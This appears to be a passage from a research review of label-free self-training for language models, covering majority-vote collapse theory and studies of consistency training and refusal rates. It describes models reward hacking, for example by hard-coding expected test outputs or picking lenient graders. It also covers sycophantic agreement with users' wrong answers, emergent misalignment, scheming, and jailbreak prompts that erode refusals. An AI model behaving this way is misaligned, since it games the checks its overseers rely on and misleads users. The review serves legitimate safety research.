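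Some successful runs were long, so collapse within about 1,000 steps isn't a general rule. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained for 80 passes over 1,351 mathematics questions, about 3,400 batches, and its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.1%. The choice of model makes a large difference. On the same questions and schedule, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 46.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct collapsed.

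In the 500-problem runs that the researchers examined closely, much of the gain came from making the model's initial majority answers more reliable. After training, the Llama model solved about 90% of the problems it could solve by majority vote before training, and a math-specialised Qwen model solved nearly all of those it could solve that way. Both also solved some problems that their initial votes had got wrong, so the first vote does not strictly limit what a model can learn to solve.

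Mehrish and Vascon report a higher success rate. Voting raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, with three runs each. None of their benchmarks had more than 500 questions.

He and colleagues also found large differences between models. When trained by vote on DAPO-17k, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while an instruction-tuned version improved before it collapsed. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B failed by step 200, but more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout training for a related model that had been trained to imitate a stronger reasoner. In both families, the base version started out less certain of its outputs and failed sooner.

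He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on true answers. For seven models, they recorded the training step at which fewer than 1% of rewards were correct, and models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training. Their definition of a correct reward requires comparing it with the reward the true answer would give, so the test needs true answers, although they list it as needing none.

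### Why more problems can be worse

The size of the training set also matters, and unexpectedly, smaller sets were more stable. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k, from 32 problems to 16,384, for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the runs on 32 problems never collapsed and those on 512 always did.

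Each step used 32 problems, so the model trained on each problem in the smallest set 600 times, each problem in the set of 512 about 38 times, and each problem in the largest set only once or twice. Too much practice on individual problems can't explain the collapse.

Shafayat et al. had suggested an explanation. On a small set, the model soon reaches a unanimous answer to each problem, and the vote then stops producing updates. On a large set, the rollouts always disagree on some problems, and the model can increase agreement on all of them by giving every problem the same answer. He et al. add that small sets change the model less overall. After 600 steps, its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

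Training on a small set can also collapse, though. Two of the three voting runs that collapsed in the study by Haoyu Wang and colleagues used the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where the models started below 1% accuracy. Voting also improved all five of their models on a benchmark of 500 problems, close to the size at which the Qwen3 model always failed. The threshold between 128 and 512 problems is specific to one model and one training setup.

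### A direction that moves every answer

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a theory of why the number of problems matters. It starts with one question that has two possible answers, A and B. Let $p$ be the probability of A, and suppose that each vote uses three rollouts. A rollout that ends in A earns the reward unless both of the others end in B, so its chance is $1-(1-p)^2$. For a rollout that ends in B, the chance is $1-p^2$. The difference between these chances is $2p-1$, and the average push on the log-odds of A is

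$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is zero at 50%, where neither answer has an advantage. It is 0.048 at 60%, peaks at 0.096 near 79%, and falls to 0.010 at 99%, where there is little left to change. At the same distances below 50%, it is equally large but negative.

If every question had its own separate weights, each would simply drift to its favoured answer. Ding adds a weight that all of the questions share. The log-odds of A on question $i$ are

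$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only that question, $v$ affects them all, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a preference for a certain number, a certain format or short answers. It is a direction in the space of weights along which many answers move the same way.

Suppose the model gives A a 60% probability on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. The two halves push the shared weight by +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If chance raises the probabilities slightly, to 62% and 42%, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039. The net push is now towards A, so the shared weight moves further that way and a small accidental bias grows.

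When the answers are more confident, a shared bias shrinks instead. If A starts at 90% on half the questions and 10% on the other half, a shift to 91% and 11% gives pushes of +0.067 and −0.076, so the net push is negative and reduces the bias. The model amplifies a shared bias between about 21% and 79%, where $F$ rises with $p$, and dampens it outside that range.

The number of problems matters because training is a race between two processes. Each question's own weights receive only a $1/N$ share of the training when there are $N$ questions, so a larger set takes longer to move its questions out of the unstable window. The shared weight receives a push from every question, and its bias grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. A large set gives the bias more time to grow. If it becomes large enough before the individual answers settle, it overturns them. For questions that all start equally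 confident, the critical number is approximately

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, $F^*$ is the maximum push of 0.096, and $F(a)$ is the push at the starting confidence $a$, measured in log-odds.

Ding checked this with simulations in which the initial majority was correct on 80% of the questions. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a favoured answer at 62%, runs with more than about 536 questions were more likely than not to collapse. In the runs that collapsed, the reward rose almost to its maximum while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every question ended with the same answer. Collapse overturned correct majorities as well as wrong ones, which cannot happen when each question sharpens separately.

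The critical number rose steeply with starting confidence, from 189 when the favoured answers started at 54% to 8,740 at 75%. When they started above 79%, no answer changed sides, even when Ding trained for ten times as long. Near the threshold, runs with identical settings could end differently, and the outcome was usually settled while the answers were still uncertain.

Ding chose the value of $\lambda$ rather than measuring it in a language model, so the closeness of 536 to the threshold that He and colleagues found is not evidence for the theory. In the simulations, doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to about a fifth. The theory does explain why larger sets are more dangerous and why models that start out less certain collapse sooner. It is also consistent with the stability of the 32 wrongly answered problems, since so few problems could settle into their separate wrong answers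 before a shared bias took over.

The theory also allows for a protective effect. If making the model surer of one answer also makes it surer of its preferred answers to other questions, questions leave the unstable window faster. In simulations where this effect was strong enough, no run collapsed at any size up to 32,768 questions. The transfer between problems that He and colleagues observed may be an example, though nobody has measured it as such.

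*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines the same issue by considering whether the errors in vote rewards, measured against true rewards, share a component across a batch of problems. Errors that point in unrelated directions can largely cancel in the model's shared weights, while a shared component adds up. The paper still describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

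### Removing the shared direction from a small network

Ding tested the causal claim on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. The network had to decide whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. Ding first trained it briefly on correct labels, to 82–92% accuracy, and then continued training it with votes of three instead of labels.

The ordinary network often collapsed, and did so more often with larger training sets. In one version, none of six runs collapsed with 16 training problems, but all six did with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which made the starting answers less certain, also increased collapse.

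Ding then changed the network to process the digits twice, with the two halves swapped the second time, and subtract one result from the other. Any change that pushed every answer the same way now cancelled out, and none of 168 runs collapsed. When Ding put a strong enough shared bias back into this version, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

The subtraction also builds in the fact that swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer, which could have helped by itself. But with the bias, a network that still had this advantage collapsed again, so the shared direction is the likely cause.

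The theory was much weaker as a forecast. Ding measured each network before the label-free training began and used a simulation to predict whether most runs would collapse. The prediction was right in 71% of 154 conditions, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulation ranked the risks well but underestimated them. Its average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, while the observed rate was 71%. One network predicted to be almost perfectly stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The forecast failed partly because it holds the links between problems fixed, while in training they change as the network learns. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

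A further experiment showed that a model can collapse without giving the same answer to everything. Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. A strong enough bonus stopped the network from settling on one answer, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had settled on another rule, which gave balanced, confident answers unrelated to the sums. Blocking the strongest shared direction had let the next strongest take over, so varied answers aren't a reliable sign that a model has avoided collapse.

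### Could a disposition be a shared direction?

A disposition might act as a shared direction because it spans many prompts, though this is an inference from Ding's theory, not one of its findings. If a single change in the weights made a model more inclined to side with users everywhere, every prompt in which a user states an opinion would push the weights toward that change, while the peculiarities of each prompt would get only a small share of the training.

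That could change which way a disposition moves. The model in the earlier example sides with mistaken users 60% of the time on half the prompts and 20% on the other half. When each prompt sharpens separately, three full rounds raise the overall rate from 40% to 49%. But with votes of three, the push towards agreeing with users is +0.048 on the first half and −0.096 on the second, which averages to a negative push. If agreeing with users were a strong shared direction, training would reduce it everywhere, and the model would come to correct users even on prompts where it had mostly agreed. With other starting rates, the same process could spread agreement to prompts where the model used to correct users.

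The theory would also make uncertain dispositions unstable. A model that almost always refuses one kind of request and almost never refuses another would keep both habits, but if it wavered on both, a small bias early in training could push it either way. Whether real dispositions behave like this depends on how strongly a language model's weights link its responses to different prompts. Ding tested biases towards particular answers in simulated questions and a digit-comparison task, but not values or attitudes towards users.

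## Does the training strengthen misaligned dispositions already present?

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute implanted known faults in language models, trained the models on their own answers and measured whether the faults had grown. Sycophancy seldom shrank, while reward hacking and a broader kind of misbehaviour shrank more often than not.

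Africa and Mani use "consistency training" to mean any method that pushes a model to agree with itself across samples, wordings or internal states without labelled answers. This includes training on self-referential rewards, but they trained most of their models to imitate a set of selected answers in a single round of fine-tuning and didn't run reinforcement learning on votes.

### Four implanted faults

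The study used 108 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show one fault. Five open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters received each of four faults, with five random seeds for each pairing of model and fault. Two 70-billion-parameter models received each fault once.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on about 1,000 low-stakes examples, then gave them 24 tasks that offered a way to cheat. For instance, a model could hard-code the expected outputs of a program's tests or choose the most lenient grader.

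Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples, in this case 3,000 pieces of subtly risky financial advice. The test had 56 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers.

For sycophancy, the training set held only about 20 problems on greatest common divisors. In each one, the user proposed the right answer and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm whatever the user proposed. When a user suggested that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 was 8, the models often agreed, although the correct answer is 6.

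A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but is unrelated to the task. The models learned to rate restaurant reviews from a set in which every review that mentioned "ambiance" was positive and every other review was negative. The test reviews did not follow this pattern.

Before consistency training, the average fault rate was 78% for sycophancy, 76% for reward hacking, 40% for spurious correlation and 18% for emergent misalignment. The researchers excluded runs in which the model had not developed the fault.

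In phase one, the researchers implanted the fault in a model. In phase two, the faulty model answered several hundred new prompts, and a consistency method turned its answers into pseudo-labels. In phase three, the researchers fine-tuned the model on those pseudo-labels and measured the fault again.

Five of the seven methods followed this recipe. Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token, which makes it the method most similar to the certainty rewards. Diverse decoding produces three answers in different ways, and a separate ranking model chooses one. Multi-view consistency asks for the answer in three formats and keeps it only if GPT-4o-mini finds that at least two agree. In self-refinement, the model drafts an answer and then writes an improved version. In self-rewarding, it grades its one answer from 0 to 5, and the grade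 becomes part of the label.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a misleading addition such as a user's mistaken answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the misleading prompt as it does to the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, to match those it produces on the plain prompt.

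### Results by fault

Sycophancy fell in 43 of 174 runs (25%), spurious correlation in 86 of 173 (50%), reward hacking in 111 of 175 (63%) and emergent misalignment in 115 of 160 (72%). If the training had no systematic effect, about half of the runs should show a fall. These counts add up to 682 runs, but the paper's text gives 602, apparently because it includes only 80 runs of BCT and ACT where the tables list 160.

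The size of the change varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani chose the share of runs with a fall as their main measure. The table gives that share for the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, followed by the average change in percentage points. The last row is a control in which the model was trained on its own greedy answers.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
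|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 28% (+2.2) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 61% (−3.9) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view consistency | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 36% (+2.5) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 48% (+0.1) | 24% (+7.8) |
| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 60% (−2.7) | 24% (+6.0) |
| BCT | 95% (−48.5) | 95% (−17.5) | 70% (−13.2) | 35% (+10.0) |
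| ACT | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−17.2) | 30% (+9.5) | 10% (+18.8) |
| Greedy self-training | 70% (−7.1) | 80% (−0.8) | 40% (+1.2) | 30% (−0.7) |

With diverse decoding and self-refinement, reward hacking fell in 20 of the 25 runs on smaller models (80%) and in neither of the two 70B runs, which makes 20 of 27 overall (74%). The paper gives the first percentage in a figure caption and the second in the main text. Including the 70B runs also lowers the average fall under diverse decoding from 27.7 points to 21.5, so reward hacking must have risen by an average of about 56 points in those two runs.

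The result for reward hacking depends heavily on BCT and ACT. Without these two methods, reward hacking fell in 72 of 135 runs, or 53%. Both methods also seem to have damaged the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, an appendix table gives average scores of 26% for BCT and 28% for ACT, against about 52% for the other methods. The exact figures are uncertain because the appendix's averages by model don't match its averages by method. A model that can no longer do a task may also be unable to cheat on it. The same damage could also affect the sycophancy scores, because the judge had to choose between "agreed" and "corrected" even if a reply was garbled.

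Harmful compliance also rose. The average score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests, went from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The starting score was so close to 0 that it had almost no room to fall. A higher score means more harmful help, although one appendix passage treats the increase as a gain in safety.

### One model accounts for most of the rise in sycophancy

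Averaged over the five methods that produce pseudo-labels, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. It rose by about 4 points on average across all five smaller models, which implies an average rise of about 0.3 points in the other three.

Sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, but it didn't necessarily rise in the rest, because a run with no change also counts as a run without a fall. The low figure is therefore compatible with the average barely moving in most models. Starting rates were also so high that some models may have had little room to get worse.

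Africa and Mani attribute the near-zero effect in the instruction-tuned model to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. They warn that developers who apply consistency training to a base model before RLHF would not have this protection. But the evidence comes from only one pair of models, and two of the three models with small average changes also appear to be base models, judging by their names.

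An instruction-tuned model has usually also had supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and that could be what protects it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares checkpoints from three open model families after each stage of training. It concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training plays a secondary role. The paper examines where sycophancy originates, not how it responds to consistency training, but the finding is a reason to test the stages separately before crediting RLHF with the protection.

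### When picking the best-scoring answer amplifies a fault

Some consistency methods sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani's Proposition 3.2 states when this makes a fault more common. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is faulty. If $Y^\star$ is the best-scoring of $k$ independent answers to one prompt, and $S_{(k)}$ is its score, then

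$$P(Y^\star\text{ is faulty})=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big]$$

Sampling more answers (a larger $k$) raises the winning score. If higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, selection raises the fault rate, and a larger $k$ raises it further. If they are less often faulty, selection lowers the fault rate.

Suppose that half of a model's answers get a high score and are faulty 50% of the time, and the other half get a low score and are faulty 30% of the time. The overall fault rate is 40%. With four samples, a low-scoring answer wins only if all four score low, which has a probability of 1/16. The selected answer is then faulty with probability

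$$\tfrac{15}{16}\times 50\%+\tfrac{1}{16}\times 30\%\approx 49\%$$

More samples could bring the selected answer's fault rate close to 50%, but not above it. If the high-scoring answers were the ones with a 30% fault rate, the best of four would be faulty only about 31% of the time.

The proposition covers how labels are chosen, not what a model learns from them. It does suggest a test that takes little compute, which is to sample some answers before training, score them and see whether the faulty ones cluster near the top.

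When the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by score, fault rates in most cases differed by less than 10 points between groups. In one typical case they ranged from 47% to 56%. With differences this small, selecting high-scoring answers can't be the main cause of large changes, such as the 28-point fall in reward hacking under diverse decoding, but it could account for small ones. For example, if high-scoring answers are faulty 45% of the time and low-scoring ones 35%, picking the highest-scoring of three raises the fault rate from 40% to 43.8%. That increase is close to the 4.2-point average rise in sycophancy under self-confidence.

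### Training without selection

Africa and Mani also measured reward hacking in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B while varying the number of candidates from one to 16. Reward hacking fell by 15% to 22%, depending on the method, even with a single candidate, when there is nothing to select. More candidates rarely reduced it further. These percentages appear to be relative to a starting rate of 22.8%, because the fall in a companion experiment with the same starting rate is reported as 39%, which would be impossible in percentage points. If so, a fall of 22% is only about 5 percentage points.

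In the companion experiment, the researchers replaced half of the pseudo-labels with labels from another model. With labels from a separate 8B model, reward hacking fell by 39%, compared with 19.5% when no labels were replaced. With labels from a 70B model, it fell by only 2.4%, compared with 24.9% when no labels were replaced. The gap between 19.5% and 24.9% gives an idea of the noise, since neither run had replaced labels. Even so, the source of the labels seems to matter a good deal.

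The authors conclude that the main cause is distributional shift, meaning that the pseudo-labels as a whole differ from what the model would ordinarily write. They measure this shift as the KL divergence between the two distributions. The explanation suits self-refinement, where the label comes from a longer prompt that includes a draft and a request to improve it. It is less convincing for a single unselected sample, which comes from nearly the same distribution as the model's ordinary answers. When a model trains on answers drawn exactly from its own distribution, the average first update is zero:

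$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

In the main experiments, the self-confidence and self-rewarding methods sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely answers, so some sharpening remains. Repeated training on a few hundred examples may also weaken a recently implanted habit, whatever those examples contain. Fine-tuning the same models on unrelated text would show how much of the fall is due to ordinary forgetting.

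In greedy self-training, a more informative control, the model writes one answer to each prompt by greedy decoding and then trains on it, with no scoring or filtering. Across 20 runs per fault, reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, matching or beating most of the consistency methods. Sycophancy fell by an average of 0.7 points, while the five consistency methods that produce pseudo-labels raised it by about 4. Africa and Mani infer that training on self-generated answers is enough to suppress brittle faults, and that the increase in sycophancy comes from scoring or selection.

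The first inference has better support than the second. Sycophancy fell in only 30% of the greedy runs, hardly more than the 25% across all runs in the study. In comparisons on the same models and seeds, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the greedy control did (p = 0.042, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Unlike the control, most of the methods sampled their answers at random, so greedy decoding itself could explain part of the difference.

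Among the five methods that produce pseudo-labels, self-refinement and self-rewarding raised sycophancy most on average. In both, the faulty model evaluates its own answer. Neither chose between candidates in the main experiments, so "selection" describes them poorly. Diverse decoding does choose between candidates, using a separate model, and it lowered sycophancy slightly.

An outside scorer was not always better. When the researchers used an independently trained reward model to pick the best answer, sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs and rose by 1.5 points on average. Reward hacking fell in 13 runs and emergent misalignment in 15. Improvement was not guaranteed because the reward model had its own preferences and could choose only among answers the faulty model had written.

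### Are coherent faults harder to remove?

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens coherent faults and suppresses brittle ones. A fault is coherent if it appears in much the same form across samples and wordings, and brittle if small changes disrupt it. For example, agreeing with the user is one simple strategy that works in any conversation, whereas each kind of reward hacking suits only certain tasks. The proposal fits the theory of sharpening.

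Researchers compared the pseudo-labels that an 8B and a 70B model produced for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' labels was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely.

This is weak evidence for the hypothesis. It covers only two of the four faults and comes from the same study that suggested the explanation. It also compares two models of different sizes, rather than one model across different samples or wordings. Answers to the reward-hacking tasks might vary more even in a model with no fault, because those tasks range from writing code to choosing a grader, while questions about common divisors have short, similar answers.

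The other faults don't fit easily either. Spurious correlation, a rule that links one word to positive ratings, seems about as stable as a habit can be, yet it showed no consistent change. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which may be true, but unless researchers measure coherence before training, they can call any fault coherent once it has grown.

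The 70B results are exploratory, with one seed for each combination of model and method. Emergent misalignment fell in every run, by 22 points on average, and spurious correlation fell in nine of ten. Sycophancy fell in four runs but rose by 8 points on average.

Independent work offers some support for the view that emergent misalignment is brittle. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that it depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) finds that it appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has nearly mastered the narrow task. Stopping fine-tuning early removed the misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of task performance.

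*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, 2026) presents evidence that the transfer of misalignment from one model to another can be quite robust. In one experiment, a misaligned teacher model only scored the tokens that a student model had sampled. The student still became misaligned, and more so than when it imitated answers the teacher had written.

A student model can also pick up sycophancy from preference data produced by a sycophantic teacher, even when the data seem unrelated to sycophancy, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). None of these studies measures whether a behaviour stays the same across one model's own samples, which is what the hypothesis is about. A direct test would first measure that stability for many faults, then check whether it predicts which ones grow.

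### The reach of the study

Africa and Mani's five pseudo-label methods differ from majority-vote reinforcement learning. The model only imitates selected answers, so nothing pushes it away from the rejected ones, and the labels come from a single round instead of a continuing loop. However, *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes one round of filtering and fine-tuning as the most common approach in earlier work. Two of the seven methods also rely on a separate model to rank or compare answers, so they are not purely self-referential.

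The faults are also artificial, and a habit implanted with 20 arithmetic problems may respond to training differently from sycophancy that developed over a model's whole training. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. They expect scheming to be coherent and goal-directed, so by their hypothesis consistency training would strengthen it, but that remains a guess.

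The word "entrench" in the paper's title refers to a higher fault rate. The researchers did not then train against sycophancy to test whether it had become harder to remove.

### When the model already behaves well

Other researchers use consistency training to make models safer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT) to Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models. Each model first answered plain questions and was then trained to respond the same way when the user suggested a wrong answer. Both methods made the models less sycophantic, with little or no loss of accuracy on plain questions.

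Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model practise on its own current answers. The model in training sees a question $\tilde{x}$ that contains a misleading hint and writes an answer $y$. A frozen copy of the starting model then scores each token of that answer as if it had seen only the plain question $x$. Training reduces the difference

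$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy. Across three models, the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1% on average, compared with 11.2% under ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers. The models also refused nearly all harmful requests from an attacker that the researchers had trained specifically to break them.

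Africa and Mani attribute the difference between these successes and their own results to the starting model. Irpan and colleagues used models that usually answer plain questions well, so copying those answers spreads good behaviour, but copying answers that already contain the fault spreads the fault. Han and colleagues state a similar limit on their method, which works only if the frozen copy behaves correctly on some prompt.

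The general point is sound, but it doesn't fully explain the sycophancy result. In Africa and Mani's example, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no user suggestion for the model to agree with. The explanation works only if the model had learned to write faulty responses even to prompts like this. Another possible cause is the damage that BCT and ACT apparently did to the models.

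Inoculation prompting fits the reconciliation better. Developers fine-tune a model on bad examples with a prompt that asks for bad behaviour. The model then tends to behave well without the prompt, but some misbehaviour returns when the prompt is restored. *two more methods for consistency training*, a summary of research that Africa supervised, reports that BCT reduced this leftover misbehaviour with little downside. Although the fault was already in the model, the training target came from its well-behaved state.

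Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used reinforcement learning to make a model treat left-wing and right-wing topics alike. Two consistency scores measured whether the model framed matching topics in the same way and whether it gave useful answers on both sides. The average of the two scores rose from 36.3% to 78.3% for Qwen3-14B.

The reward came from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed a detailed rubric and compared answers with left-leaning and right-leaning examples. Despite the method's name, this reward is external, so the result doesn't show that self-agreement makes a model politically fair. Phan and colleagues also reward helpfulness, because a model can achieve balance by hedging or refusing on every topic.

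Consistency can also make a model easier to oversee. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trains a model's explanations to match its behaviour. This training led models to state rules that better predicted when they would refuse. A model could meet the same objective by accurately describing a bad habit, which would help people find the habit but not remove it.

Even when consistency training reduces sycophancy, it may only teach a model to pay less attention to users' suggestions. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small instruction-tuned models with four such methods, including BCT and ACT. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much. The effect was usually much weaker when the suggestion came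 after the answer options, because in training it had always come before the question.

The control for self-training trained the models on their own answers to plain questions, mixed with general instruction data, without showing them any suggestions. This made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more likely to follow suggestions, but it made Gemma-2-2B less likely to, by two-thirds as much as BCT did. Training on a model's own answers can therefore have opposite effects even on two instruction-tuned models.

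Gupta and colleagues also examined a small set of attention heads (components that move information between parts of a prompt) known to carry a suggestion through to the answer. After consistency training, the researchers reset these heads to the values they would have had without the suggestion. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors that suggestions caused, about as much as before training. The trained models therefore still used this pathway, though it affected their answers less. Fine-tuning these models on harmless instruction data then made them follow wrong suggestions more often again. It had a similar effect on the original models, which suggests that ordinary later training can increase this form of sycophancy without any self-agreement reward.

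## What happens to refusals and harmful compliance?

Africa and Mani mostly trained models to imitate selected answers. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) instead ran the full reinforcement-learning loop. They used test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) to train five instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) and measured how often each gave harmful answers before and after training.

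The training questions were competition math problems. Some runs also included jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals. These prompts came from JailbreakV-28k, WildJailbreak and a set tuned to defeat Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and there were 60% as many of them as math problems. Training normally lasted 250 updates of eight prompts each, with 64 rollouts per vote and no KL penalty. The attack success rate is the percentage of jailbreak prompts whose answers were classified as harmful by Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier.

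### Training on mathematics alone

Training the models only on math problems barely changed their safety. Across five models and three jailbreak collections, the attack success rate changed by 6 percentage points or less in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the remaining comparison, it fell from 35% to 5%.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, found a much larger effect. They trained three instruction-tuned models for 500 updates with EVOL-RL, a label-free method that combines majority voting with a bonus for novelty. On 520 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 69.9% in Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% in Gemma-2-2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% in Llama-3.2-1B.

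Both studies included Llama-3.2-1B, and Khattar and colleagues saw its attack success change by at most 2 points. One possible reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues trained on eight times as many prompts. Liu and colleagues also counted refusals, and a reply that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful.

The loss of refusals may have little to do with self-agreement. Liu and colleagues saw a similar fall with Absolute Zero, in which a model trains on coding problems it sets itself, with answers checked by running the code. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a coding model gave safe responses 63.5% of the time after Absolute Zero training. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the original model on the problems it had solved correctly during that training, the rate was 52.25%. Training on correct answers to harmless problems can evidently reduce refusals without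 any self-referential reward.

But external rewards don't always have this effect. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that models trained on verifiable math and coding tasks kept or improved their safety on five benchmarks. They also analysed the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. For a single prompt, their derivation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]},\qquad w=e^{r/\beta}$$

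where $s$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and $r$ is the reward. If safe answers earn no more or less reward than unsafe ones, the safety rate stays the same. Almost every answer to a math problem is safe, so the covariance there is close to zero whatever the reward. The formula covers only the prompt in training, though, so it can't rule out side effects on other prompts. When harmful requests enter the training data, what matters is whether the reward favours refusals.

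### Harmful requests in the training data

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training on each mixture. For the last column, the researchers mixed in ordinary instructions instead of jailbreaks and tested the models on JailbreakV-28k.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Tuned set | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 | 27 → 38 |
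| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 | 4 → 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 | 1 → 3 |

With jailbreaks in the mixture, attack success fell in 13 of 15 cases, stayed at 1% in one and rose in one.

Some of these changes are hard to interpret. The paper reports that the untrained Llama-3.2-1B had an attack success rate of 18% on the tuned set in this experiment but 0% in the math-only one. Llama-3.2-3B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell further after training on math alone (to 5%) than after training on a mixture that included WildJailbreak prompts.

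Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL reinforces whichever behaviour dominates on the added prompts. This fits the 12 cases in which the attack success rate started below 50%. In the three cases that started above 50%, the rate rose from 82% to 94% in one, barely moved from 90% in another, and fell from 74% to zero in the third.

The result for Llama-3-8B is not much of a problem for the conclusion, because a model that already complies 90% of the time has little room to get worse. The fall from 74% to zero is a bigger problem. The average could hide differences between prompts, but a model that complies 74% of the time overall must comply at least half the time on at least 48% of prompts. If training had strengthened the more common behaviour on each prompt, attack success would have stayed near 48% or higher.

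### How a minority of refusals can win the vote

When a response had no short final answer, Khattar and colleagues' program used the end of the text as the label for counting votes. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, so their votes add up, while the votes for harmful answers are split among many different endings. The researchers use this to explain why refusals grew more strongly than harmful compliance did. It could also explain how refusals won the vote where they were in the minority.

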